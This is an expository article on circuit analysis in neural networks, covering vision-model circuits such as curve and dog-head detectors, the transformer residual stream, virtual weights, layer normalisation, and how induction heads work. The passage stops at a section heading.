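# Circuit analysis in transformers and the limits set by the shared residual stream

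## Networks as graphs and the first circuits in vision models

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers treat the network as a graph, with small computing units as its nodes and the influence of one unit on another as its edges. They then search for the subgraph, called a circuit, that produces a given behaviour, such as recognising a dog's head in a photograph or continuing a repeated phrase. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to translate a network's learned numbers into an algorithm a person can follow. Circuit analysis began with image classifiers in the late 2010s and then moved to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

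### The vocabulary of networks and transformers

A neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In the vision networks discussed below that function is ReLU, which replaces any negative sum with zero:

activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs, which changes with the input. Training sets the weights and the constant b, which then stay fixed. Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

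The activations of a layer with n neurons form a point in an n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a linear combination of neurons, such as 0.8 of one plus 0.6 of another. The simplest direction is a single neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction, such as "this patch of the image contains a curve" or "this text is Python code". *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, on the researcher Neel Nanda's website, notes that the idea is fuzzy and that researchers have not settled whether something no human can interpret still counts as a feature.

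Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the text that came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, and 10.8 nats if the model spread its probability evenly over 50,000 options. If a change to the model raises its average loss by 0.1 nats, the probability of the correct text has typically fallen by about a tenth.

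To find out what depends on a component, researchers ablate it. They run the network with the component's output replaced by zero, by its average over many inputs, or by some other reference value, and measure what changes. Later layers may never receive a zero there in normal operation, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual value itself. Using the average keeps the output at its usual level and removes only the variation between inputs.

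A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of around 50,000. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, an embedding table turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve blocks follow, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Each attention layer has 12 heads. For every position in the text, a head computes how much to draw from that position and each earlier one, then copies information in those proportions. No other component moves information between positions. The MLP layer handles each position separately, expanding the vector to 3,072 neurons, applying a non-linear function and mapping the result back to 768 numbers. In a transformer, the word "neuron" refers only to these MLP units. Every layer adds its output to a running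 total at each position, called the residual stream. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts that total into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any other token by e, about 2.7.

### Three claims about a vision model

Researchers first searched systematically for circuits in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, which is an older architecture than the transformer. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and has around 10,000 neurons. In 2020 the online journal Distill began the Circuits thread, a series of short articles based on the premise that a group of people could go through all of these neurons one at a time.

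The thread's opening essay came from a team at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

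Olah and colleagues called all three of their claims speculative and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought strong claims were worth making despite that risk.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" defines a circuit in its glossary as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons or directions, and later work built on this definition. An edge connects two nodes if they are in adjacent layers. If the nodes are neurons, the edge's weight is the network's weight between them. If they are directions n₁ and n₂, the weight is the single number n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the two layers. In a convolutional network, the same neuron operates at every position of the image and takes its input from a small window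 around that position, so the edge between two neurons is a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position.

The adjacent-layer rule suits a network in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before. Even in InceptionV1 the rule had to be adjusted, because some layers pass their input through a narrow bottleneck before the main convolution, and the neurons in the bottleneck are hard to interpret. The team therefore multiplied the successive weight matrices together and ignored the non-linearity between them. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) describes these "expanded weights" and a case in which they mislead. Certain boundary detectors respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction, so fine texture excites them by one route and inhibits them by another. The two effects cancel in the expanded weights, which makes fine texture appear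 to have no influence.

In a transformer the rule fails outright, because each layer receives the sum of what all earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that transformers needed a rather different approach from the InceptionV1 work. Current work on vision has followed this approach. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) defines the edges of a circuit in a vision transformer as residual-stream connections between components.

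### The dispute over meaningful features

In 2020, many researchers almost took for granted that some neurons track recognisable things. Others thought the reported cases were mistakes, and could cite evidence. Geirhos and colleagues had argued in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. Brendel and Bethge reported in 2019 that a model limited to small local patches classified ImageNet surprisingly well. The same year, Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier) to patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. Other work suggested that interpretable neurons, where they exist, matter less to a network than uninterpretable ones. Olah and colleagues thought the disagreement was partly about words, because researchers had no clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that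 happens to correlate with an object.

Nearly everyone accepted that early layers contain edge detectors, but many doubted that later layers contain detectors for ears or faces. Curve detectors became the main test case because they lie between these two kinds of feature.

### The curve-detector circuit

Ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Their input comes mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

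The edge between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation is a 5×5 grid of weights. The strong positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the later neuron detects, and the weights around it are slightly negative or close to zero. These weights can be read directly as an algorithm. The earlier neuron raises the later one's activation at each point along the arc where it detects a piece of curve running in the right direction. If the earlier neuron prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way lowers the later neuron's activation. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the arc that fits better. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the later detector, a symmetry that Olah and colleagues call equivariance.

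The grids are expanded weights, so they leave out one ReLU. The team did not understand the role of a long tail of small weights from other neurons.

Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) supplied much of the detail.

1. *Feature visualisation.* An optimiser adjusts an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even with an added term that rewarded variety. This is causal evidence, because everything in the image is there for having raised the activation.
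2. *Dataset examples.* The ImageNet images that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned.
3. *Synthetic examples.* The team drew curves of many orientations, radii and backgrounds. The neurons fired near their preferred orientation and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Some simple drawings drove the activation 24 standard deviations above its average.
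4. *Joint tuning.* When an image that excites one neuron rotates, that neuron gradually falls silent and the one with the next orientation starts to fire.
5. *Implementation.* The weights leading into the neuron spell out a way of detecting curves, as described above.
6. *Use.* The neurons in later layers that draw on curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
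7. *Handwritten circuits.* The team set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, found that its artificial curve neurons approximate the real ones across a range of radii and orientations.

Visual neuroscientists had long used dataset examples, synthetic stimuli and tuning curves. The evidence from weights was new, and the handwritten circuit is probably the most demanding test, since a wrong reading of the weights would be unlikely to yield a working copy. A working copy cannot show that the original neurons do nothing else, though, and the dataset evidence on that point is less clear than the summary suggests. One of the ten neurons, 3b:379, fires in 11% of cases, mostly weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Weighted by how much each level of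 activation contributes to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves together made up 55%. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and to misfires on noisy images, and further analysis did reveal faint curves that the labelling had missed. Their explanation is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the judgement of the people who proposed the hypothesis. They also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve moved the activation by several standard deviations.

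The ten curve-detector neurons leave two wide gaps between their preferred orientations, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues attributed partly to "double curve" neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the same layer. This auxiliary network rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Several of the learned directions were curve detectors that filled gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton raised the penalty on having many features active. Gorton presents these as early examples, without a systematic survey. Still, counting neurons had missed some curve detectors, even though curve detectors were probably the best-described neurons in the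 network.

### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet contains about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for detecting dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit across four layers that detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. They then feed into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

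The spatial detail in the weights bears on the texture dispute. Units for a head joined to a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. This circuit therefore depends on how the parts are arranged, whereas a network could have recognised dogs from fur, eyes and snouts in any arrangement. This is only one circuit, and Olah and colleagues note that more direct routes also run from the parts of a head to the later head detectors, bypassing the left and right pathways. They did not measure how much of the network's dog recognition passes through those pathways.

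### Neurons with several meanings

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and called these neurons polysemantic. Neuron 4e:55, deeper in the network, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation rules out a subtle shared property, because the images it produces contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

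A car circuit suggests how some neurons come to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars and little else, responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no such clean car detector, and the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixture is unlikely to be a failure to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear together and later layers can still distinguish them.

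Polysemantic neurons make the weights between them hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them has to stand for 5 × 5 = 25 possible relations between meanings. Some of those relations may be part of a real computation while others are side effects of several meanings sharing a neuron, and nobody can examine them separately because there is only one number. The curve grids could be read because the neurons at both ends had, as far as anyone could tell, one meaning each. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features or to train networks that never became polysemantic. Neither method existed at the time, and Gorton later called polysemantic neurons a roadblock to the original project.

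### What would count as being wrong

In 2020, interpretability researchers had no agreed standard of evidence. Some wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and others wanted studies of whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it. Circuits suited this approach because they are small. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do, and if the circuit is small enough, the prediction can be worked out mathematically.

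The essay presented this more as a standard than as a record of tests passed, and the weight-editing test of the dog-head circuit was still a plan. The approach also gains rigour by narrowing the question. Olah and colleagues expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits, but they had not demonstrated this. The team first allowed a week for the curve family and spent months on it. By contrast, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the thread's catalogue of early neurons, states that many of its entries rest on a few minutes' inspection. Five years later, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still listed a zoomed-out understanding of the model as future work.

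### Universality, then and now

Olah and colleagues said they had only anecdotal evidence for their third claim. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and coarse detail on the other) in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They had also found some low-level features in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. Earlier studies had found correlated neurons in different networks, but neurons that detect different features can also correlate, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector would. Proper evidence would require finding the same features over several layers of several models, with the same pattern of weights between them.

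"Zoom In" presents universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form across different models, as inessential to the programme but important in determining what kind of research it could support. If the claim held strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it failed, they would have to study a few important models one by one and hope that those models did not change every year.

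Later results support a weaker version. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied the similarities between 162 vision models' representations of 22,248 object images. They decomposed each model's similarities into 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how reliably it recurs in the other models. Human raters found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, against 4% of the most universal, so the dimensions that models share do tend to be interpretable. But the model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to each model's overall similarity structure, so a catalogue of the shared ones would omit a large part of every model.

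The most striking support came from biology. Olah and colleagues had remarked that it would be very strong evidence if artificial networks predicted a feature that scientists later found in brains, and that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors were a candidate. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice and trained a network to predict their responses. They then used the network to synthesise images that should excite particular neurons, and showed those images to the same mice. Many neurons responded to a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view and to a texture that could shift about in the other. In roughly three quarters of the neurons sampled, the part with the shifting texture responded best to finer detail. Ding and colleagues note the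 close parallel with high-low frequency detectors, but this is a parallel between features and leaves open whether similar connections produce them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges that how far artificial and biological networks correspond in general remains controversial.

Circuits have proved harder to match across models than features. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that small networks trained on identical data to add numbers modulo n had learned entirely different circuits, an apparent counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reopened the question by finding that these networks learn representations with equivalent geometry. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code across two programming languages and found that the same concepts had dedicated circuits in both models.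 However, the layers that processed those concepts differed, as did the way the circuits built up over depth. Two models are too few to say why. If the pattern holds more widely, a researcher who has mapped a circuit in one model can expect the next model to represent the same concept, but will have to find the circuit again.

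## How the residual stream connects every part of a transformer

Every transformer layer reads the residual stream, so a circuit's edges cannot be limited to adjacent layers. Writing the stream as a sum shows which edges the circuit needs.

### The stream as a sum

Let x₀ be the embedding at one token position. In GPT-2 it is a vector for the token plus a vector for its position. Each layer computes an update F from the current total and adds it:

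x₁ = x₀ + F₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + F₂(x₁) = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁)

Repeating the substitution up to layer n gives

xₙ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + Fₙ(xₙ₋₁)

Attention layers and MLP layers count separately here. An attention layer also reads the stream's values at earlier positions, which the notation omits. The stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues built their 2021 framework on this identity. They describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

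A later component begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix of input weights, W. Multiplication distributes over addition:

W xₙ = W x₀ + W F₁(x₀) + … + W Fₙ(xₙ₋₁)

Every earlier layer has its own term in this sum, so layer 1 can feed layer 12 directly. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds the negative of that output. The graph therefore needs an edge from every component to every later one.

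An early activation can affect a late one directly or through the layers in between, and an analysis has to separate the two kinds of effect. The partial derivative of the late activation with respect to the early one combines the direct effect with all the indirect ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) isolates the direct effect, which may skip many layers, by controlling how gradients flow in the backward pass.

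### Virtual weights

In a two-dimensional stream, an early neuron might write the vector (2, 1) times its activation, and a neuron several layers later might read the stream with input weights (3, −4). Each unit of activation in the early neuron then adds 2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) = 2 to the later neuron's input. This 2 is a virtual weight, which follows from the model's parameters but is not one of them. For whole layers, the virtual weights form the matrix product W_in W_out, where W_out holds the earlier layer's output weights and W_in the later layer's input weights.

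In GPT-2 Small, any two MLP layers have 3,072 × 3,072 virtual weights between them, about 9.4 million, and all of them share the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Virtual weights serve the same purpose as the grids of weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, and a researcher can compute them without running the model. They connect components at the same token position, so a neuron's output has to pass through an attention head to affect another position.

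### Attention heads as separate nodes

An attention layer's output is exactly the sum of separate writes to the residual stream, one per head, although code usually treats the layer as one unit. In GPT-2 Small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces a result vector of 64 numbers. The layer stacks these into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a 768 × 768 output matrix. This matrix divides into 12 blocks of 64 columns, each of which multiplies only one head's result, and the 12 products add up to the layer's output. Circuit analysis can therefore treat each head as its own node. Heads in the same layer cannot feed one another because they all read the stream before any of them has written to it.

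Two formulas describe a head that moves information from position j to position i:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ / √64

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

W_Q, W_K and W_V turn the stream into queries, keys and values, and W_O is the head's block of the output matrix. The softmax function converts the scores for all available positions j into the attention pattern A, whose weights are positive and sum to 1. The head depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product W_QᵀW_K, the QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and on W_V and W_O only through W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there.

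Once a head's attention scores are known, the softmax is its only remaining non-linear step. If a researcher records every attention pattern in a model without MLP layers or normalisation, then runs the model again with those patterns frozen, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. This function holds only for that prompt, because another prompt would produce different patterns.

### Path expansion in the smallest models

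Elhage and colleagues used this linearity to rewrite a model as a sum of paths from tokens to logits. The simplest case is a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it:

logits(i) = W_U W_E tᵢ

Here tᵢ is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token at position i, W_E is the embedding and W_U is the unembedding. The model has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The same term appears in the expansion of every larger transformer, as the direct path.

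Adding one attention layer and multiplying out the product gives

logits(i) = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

where h runs over the heads and W_OV is short for W_O W_V. For each head, W_U W_OV W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry gives the change in an output token's logit per unit of attention to a source token. A second table, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, gives the attention score between any two tokens, leaving position aside. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

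Together the tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "source … destination → next token". Many of the largest entries in the trained models involve copying. For example, the models' tokeniser stores " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads according to a measure based on eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue of the OV table means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits, but a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of a particular token. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, one of the framework's creators, explained that the measure used eigenvalues as a substitute for features, which nobody could extract in 2021. In terms of features, a copying head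 should convert "X is present" into "say X".

The tables also predict a specific kind of mistake, because one relates source to destination, the other relates source to output, and neither represents all three tokens jointly. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) treats this as a general limit of attention between pairs of tokens and proposes a variant with three-way terms that would avoid it.

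### Whether one-layer models are tables of skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of bigram and skip-trigram tables that can be read from the weights. This description is mathematically false because a head's attention weights sum to 1, so more attention to one token means less attention to the others.

A small task illustrates the difference. A model is given a 1 or a 2, then a 3 or a 4, then an equals sign, and must predict whether the sum is even or odd. Knowing only one of the numbers leaves the odds at 50:50, and adding skip-trigrams does not help. Let a and b be the amounts by which 1 and 2 shift the output towards "even", and c and d the amounts for 3 and 4. Correct answers for 1+3 and 2+4 require a + c and b + d to be positive, so a + b + c + d must be positive. Correct answers for 1+4 and 2+3 require the same total to be negative,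 so no values give the right answer for all four sums.

Two attention heads can solve the task. One head attends overwhelmingly to a 2 if there is one, and copies nothing from it. Otherwise it attends to the second number and writes "even" for 3 or "odd" for 4. The other head attends overwhelmingly to a 1 if there is one, and copies nothing from it. Otherwise it attends to the second number and writes "odd" for 3 or "even" for 4. Each head's attention pattern can therefore switch off its output, which no single entry in the tables shows.

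Much of the 2021 account still holds. The QK table gives correct scores and the OV table gives the correct effect per unit of attention, so the logits are exactly the sum in the formula once the attention pattern is known. Elhage and colleagues had noted that the pattern depends on every available source token. But an analyst cannot predict the effect of a skip-trigram from its own entries alone, because skip-trigrams compete for attention and the outcome depends on which tokens occur together in the text. The analyst therefore has to study the weights alongside the data. The even-or-odd task is a constructed case, and how much trained language models rely on such competition is an empirical question.

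### Counting edges and paths in GPT-2 Small

With a second attention layer, heads can use what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. This is called composition, and it takes three forms, depending on whether the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries, keys or values. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition moves information in two steps, so if the attention patterns are held fixed, the two heads act as one "virtual attention head" with attention pattern A₂A₁ and OV matrix W_OV₂W_OV₁.

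The numbers grow quickly even in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads:

| What is counted | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| Head pairs in adjacent layers only | 11 × 144 | 1,584 |
| Head pairs with one in any earlier layer | 66 × 144 | 9,504 |
| Edges, counting Q, K and V separately | 3 × 9,504 | 28,512 |
| Paths through heads alone, attention frozen | 13¹² | about 2.3 × 10¹³ |

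There are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer out of 12. At each layer, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them by staying in the residual stream, which gives 13 options. One path goes through no heads, 144 go through one, and 9,504 go through two. The remaining 23 trillion or so go through three or more. These figures exclude MLP layers.

Most of these connections may be negligible. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most heads showed no substantial composition, and removing the virtual attention heads had little effect on the loss. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models. Nobody can inspect trillions of paths, so circuit analysis needs ways to find the few that matter, such as composition scores computed from the weights.

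### Direct logit attribution

The last step of a transformer is also a multiplication, so the final logits split into one contribution per component. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's write by the unembedding vector of a chosen token. Researchers often use the difference between two tokens' vectors, which shows how much each component raised one token's logit relative to the other's. The related logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to the whole stream at an intermediate layer rather than to each write separately.

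*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the decomposition to find which components write the answer when a model picks a label from examples in its prompt. In a Qwen model, 14 heads account for half of the direct swing between two labels, and 46 account for 80%. In SmolLM3, the figures are 8 and 45. So a few heads account for much of the answer, and the rest is spread across many others.

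The method assigns credit to the last component that wrote a piece of information, even if that component only passed on what an earlier one had computed. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes what the direct path misses. Later heads may amplify or cancel what an early head writes, and cancellation can give the score the wrong sign. An early head may also write something that favours the answer only after an MLP layer has transformed it, so the head's direct score doesn't reflect that contribution. Scores for early layers are therefore less reliable than scores for late ones.

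*IG-Lens* (2026) points out that contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. With two candidate tokens, adding 1 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 99% to 99.6%.

### Layer normalisation as a rescaling

The algebra so far has ignored a step that GPT-2 applies whenever a layer reads the stream, and once more before the unembedding:

LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

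Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the stream vector, and γ and β are learned. Everything except the division by σ is a fixed operation that a researcher can fold into neighbouring weights. But σ depends on the whole stream, so a component can affect almost any later component by changing σ, even if the virtual weight between them is zero.

Researchers usually hold σ constant at the value it had when the model ran. Elhage and colleagues argued that this does limited harm, because σ rescales all paths through a given normalisation step by the same factor. Paths that go through different layers are harder to compare.

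Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested how well direct logit attribution approximates a head's true direct effect. To measure that effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, let the model recompute σ, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. In GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution differed from the measured effect by an average of 49% of the effect's size. They then replaced σ with a constant throughout the model and fine-tuned the model to compensate. The error fell to zero, as it must when σ is constant.

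Despite the 49% error, the decomposition is correct for the recorded σ, since the contributions sum to the logit the model produced, apart from constant terms. Readers often take it as a forecast of what would happen if the component were absent, and it is unreliable for this. The test may also overstate the practical problem, because a change in σ that moved every logit by a similar amount would count as error but barely affect the probabilities.

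In the same experiment, removing normalisation from the four sizes of GPT-2 raised their loss by only 0.03 to 0.10 nats compared with the best versions that kept it. The loss was measured on filtered text from the Pile, a large public text collection. But the models became overconfident. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer that shift all logits about equally, which on its own leaves the probabilities unchanged. They work by changing σ, so direct logit attribution with a frozen σ would miss their function. Ablating the top three raised the loss in the original model and had no effect in the one without normalisation.

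### The missing MLP layers

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness. Path expansion works up to a neuron's input and again from its output, but not through the non-linear function between them, because applying that function to a sum is not the same as applying it to each term and adding the results.

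In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) extend the freezing trick to these layers. They record each neuron's activation in one run and use it as a fixed weight on the vector the neuron writes. They then trace credit for a logit backwards, dividing each neuron's share among earlier components according to how much each contributed to the neuron's input. This produces a linear graph of the whole model for a single prompt.

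To test the graph's edges, Chen and colleagues computed how strongly each component acts on all later attention or MLP layers, then removed its write from the input to those layers. Across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the predicted strength and the damage from removal was 0.72 to 0.96 within layers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, even when the task under study was absent. They conclude that contribution and causal effect can differ, and that their graph complements interventions but does not replace them. A frozen graph also cannot predict how active a neuron would have been on a different input.

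### Individual coordinates of the stream

Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so no single coordinate should have a particular meaning. If someone rotated the stream and applied the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, all 768 coordinates would change, but the model would compute the same function, normalisation aside. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

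Trained models deviate from this. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They measured it with kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a distribution has many extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a stream vector would follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured value was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

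The researchers then tested possible causes of the extreme values. Replacing layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which rules out rounding errors in the forward pass. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as normal ones, so transformers do not need the special coordinates. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each parameter.

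Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs does not affect Adam, but a general rotation does. In one matrix-fitting experiment, a rotation changed the fitted matrix by about a third of its size.

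The finding matters for methods that examine the stream one coordinate at a time, but not for virtual weights and path expansions, which are the same in any basis. A large coordinate may be a by-product of training, although Caples and Neuhaus report early evidence that some learned features line up with the outliers.

### Streams that are not plain sums

Some recent models no longer add every layer's output to the residual stream with equal weight. Attention Residuals, a 2026 design by the Kimi Team, gives each layer a weighted average of the earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, in which a softmax computes the weights from those outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large model that uses a version needing fewer resources, with plain sums inside blocks of eight layers and learned weights between blocks. Hyper-connections instead maintain several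 streams and mix them through learned matrices. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not extend naturally to models with several.

Attention Residuals still connect every layer to every later one, but the strength of each connection now varies with the input. Researchers can therefore no longer compute a virtual weight by multiplying two fixed matrices. They have to record the mixing weights on each prompt and freeze them, as they do with attention patterns.

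## Induction heads, a circuit read from the weights

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and the current token is A, the head raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers and explained them largely from the weights. The explanation depends on composition, in which a later head uses what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream.

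### Measuring composition

Let W_OV₁ be the earlier head's OV matrix, and let W_QK₂ (short for W_QᵀW_K) and W_OV₂ be the later head's QK and OV matrices. Each of the three forms of composition has its own matrix product:

| Form | Product | What it affects in the later head |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | W_QK₂ᵀ W_OV₁ | The query at the current position |
| K-composition | W_QK₂ W_OV₁ | The keys at the positions it can attend to |
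| V-composition | W_OV₂ W_OV₁ | The information it copies |

The composition score divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK₂ W_OV₁‖ / (‖W_QK₂‖ ‖W_OV₁‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads only directions that the earlier head never writes to, and it cannot exceed 1. Because of the division, a head does not score highly just for having large weights. Unrelated matrices still overlap a little by chance, with a score of about 1/√768, or 0.036, in a stream of 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

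### How an induction head works

Take the sequence A B C A, with positions numbered 1 to 4.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back from every token and adds the identity of the token it finds there to the stream. Position 2 now holds two pieces of information: its own token is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 2 represents A, the key at position 3 represents B and the key at position 4 represents C. The query matches the key at position 2, and most of the attention goes there.
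3. The head's OV circuit reads the other piece of information at position 2, the identity of B, and raises B's logit.

The same steps appear in the algebra. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the preceding position, the stream at position j contains W_E tⱼ + W_OV₁ W_E tⱼ₋₁, leaving out the other heads. Substituting this into the formula for the attention score produces several terms, one of which is

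tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK₂ W_OV₁ W_E) tⱼ₋₁

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token before position j. For induction, its entries should be large where the two tokens are the same. This is K-composition because the extra factor W_OV₁ is on the key side.

A standard one-layer model cannot do this, because the key at B's position contains no information about the token that preceded B. It also has to learn its skip-trigrams separately for particular tokens, whereas the induction rule works for any A and B. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect.

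### The evidence in the two-layer model

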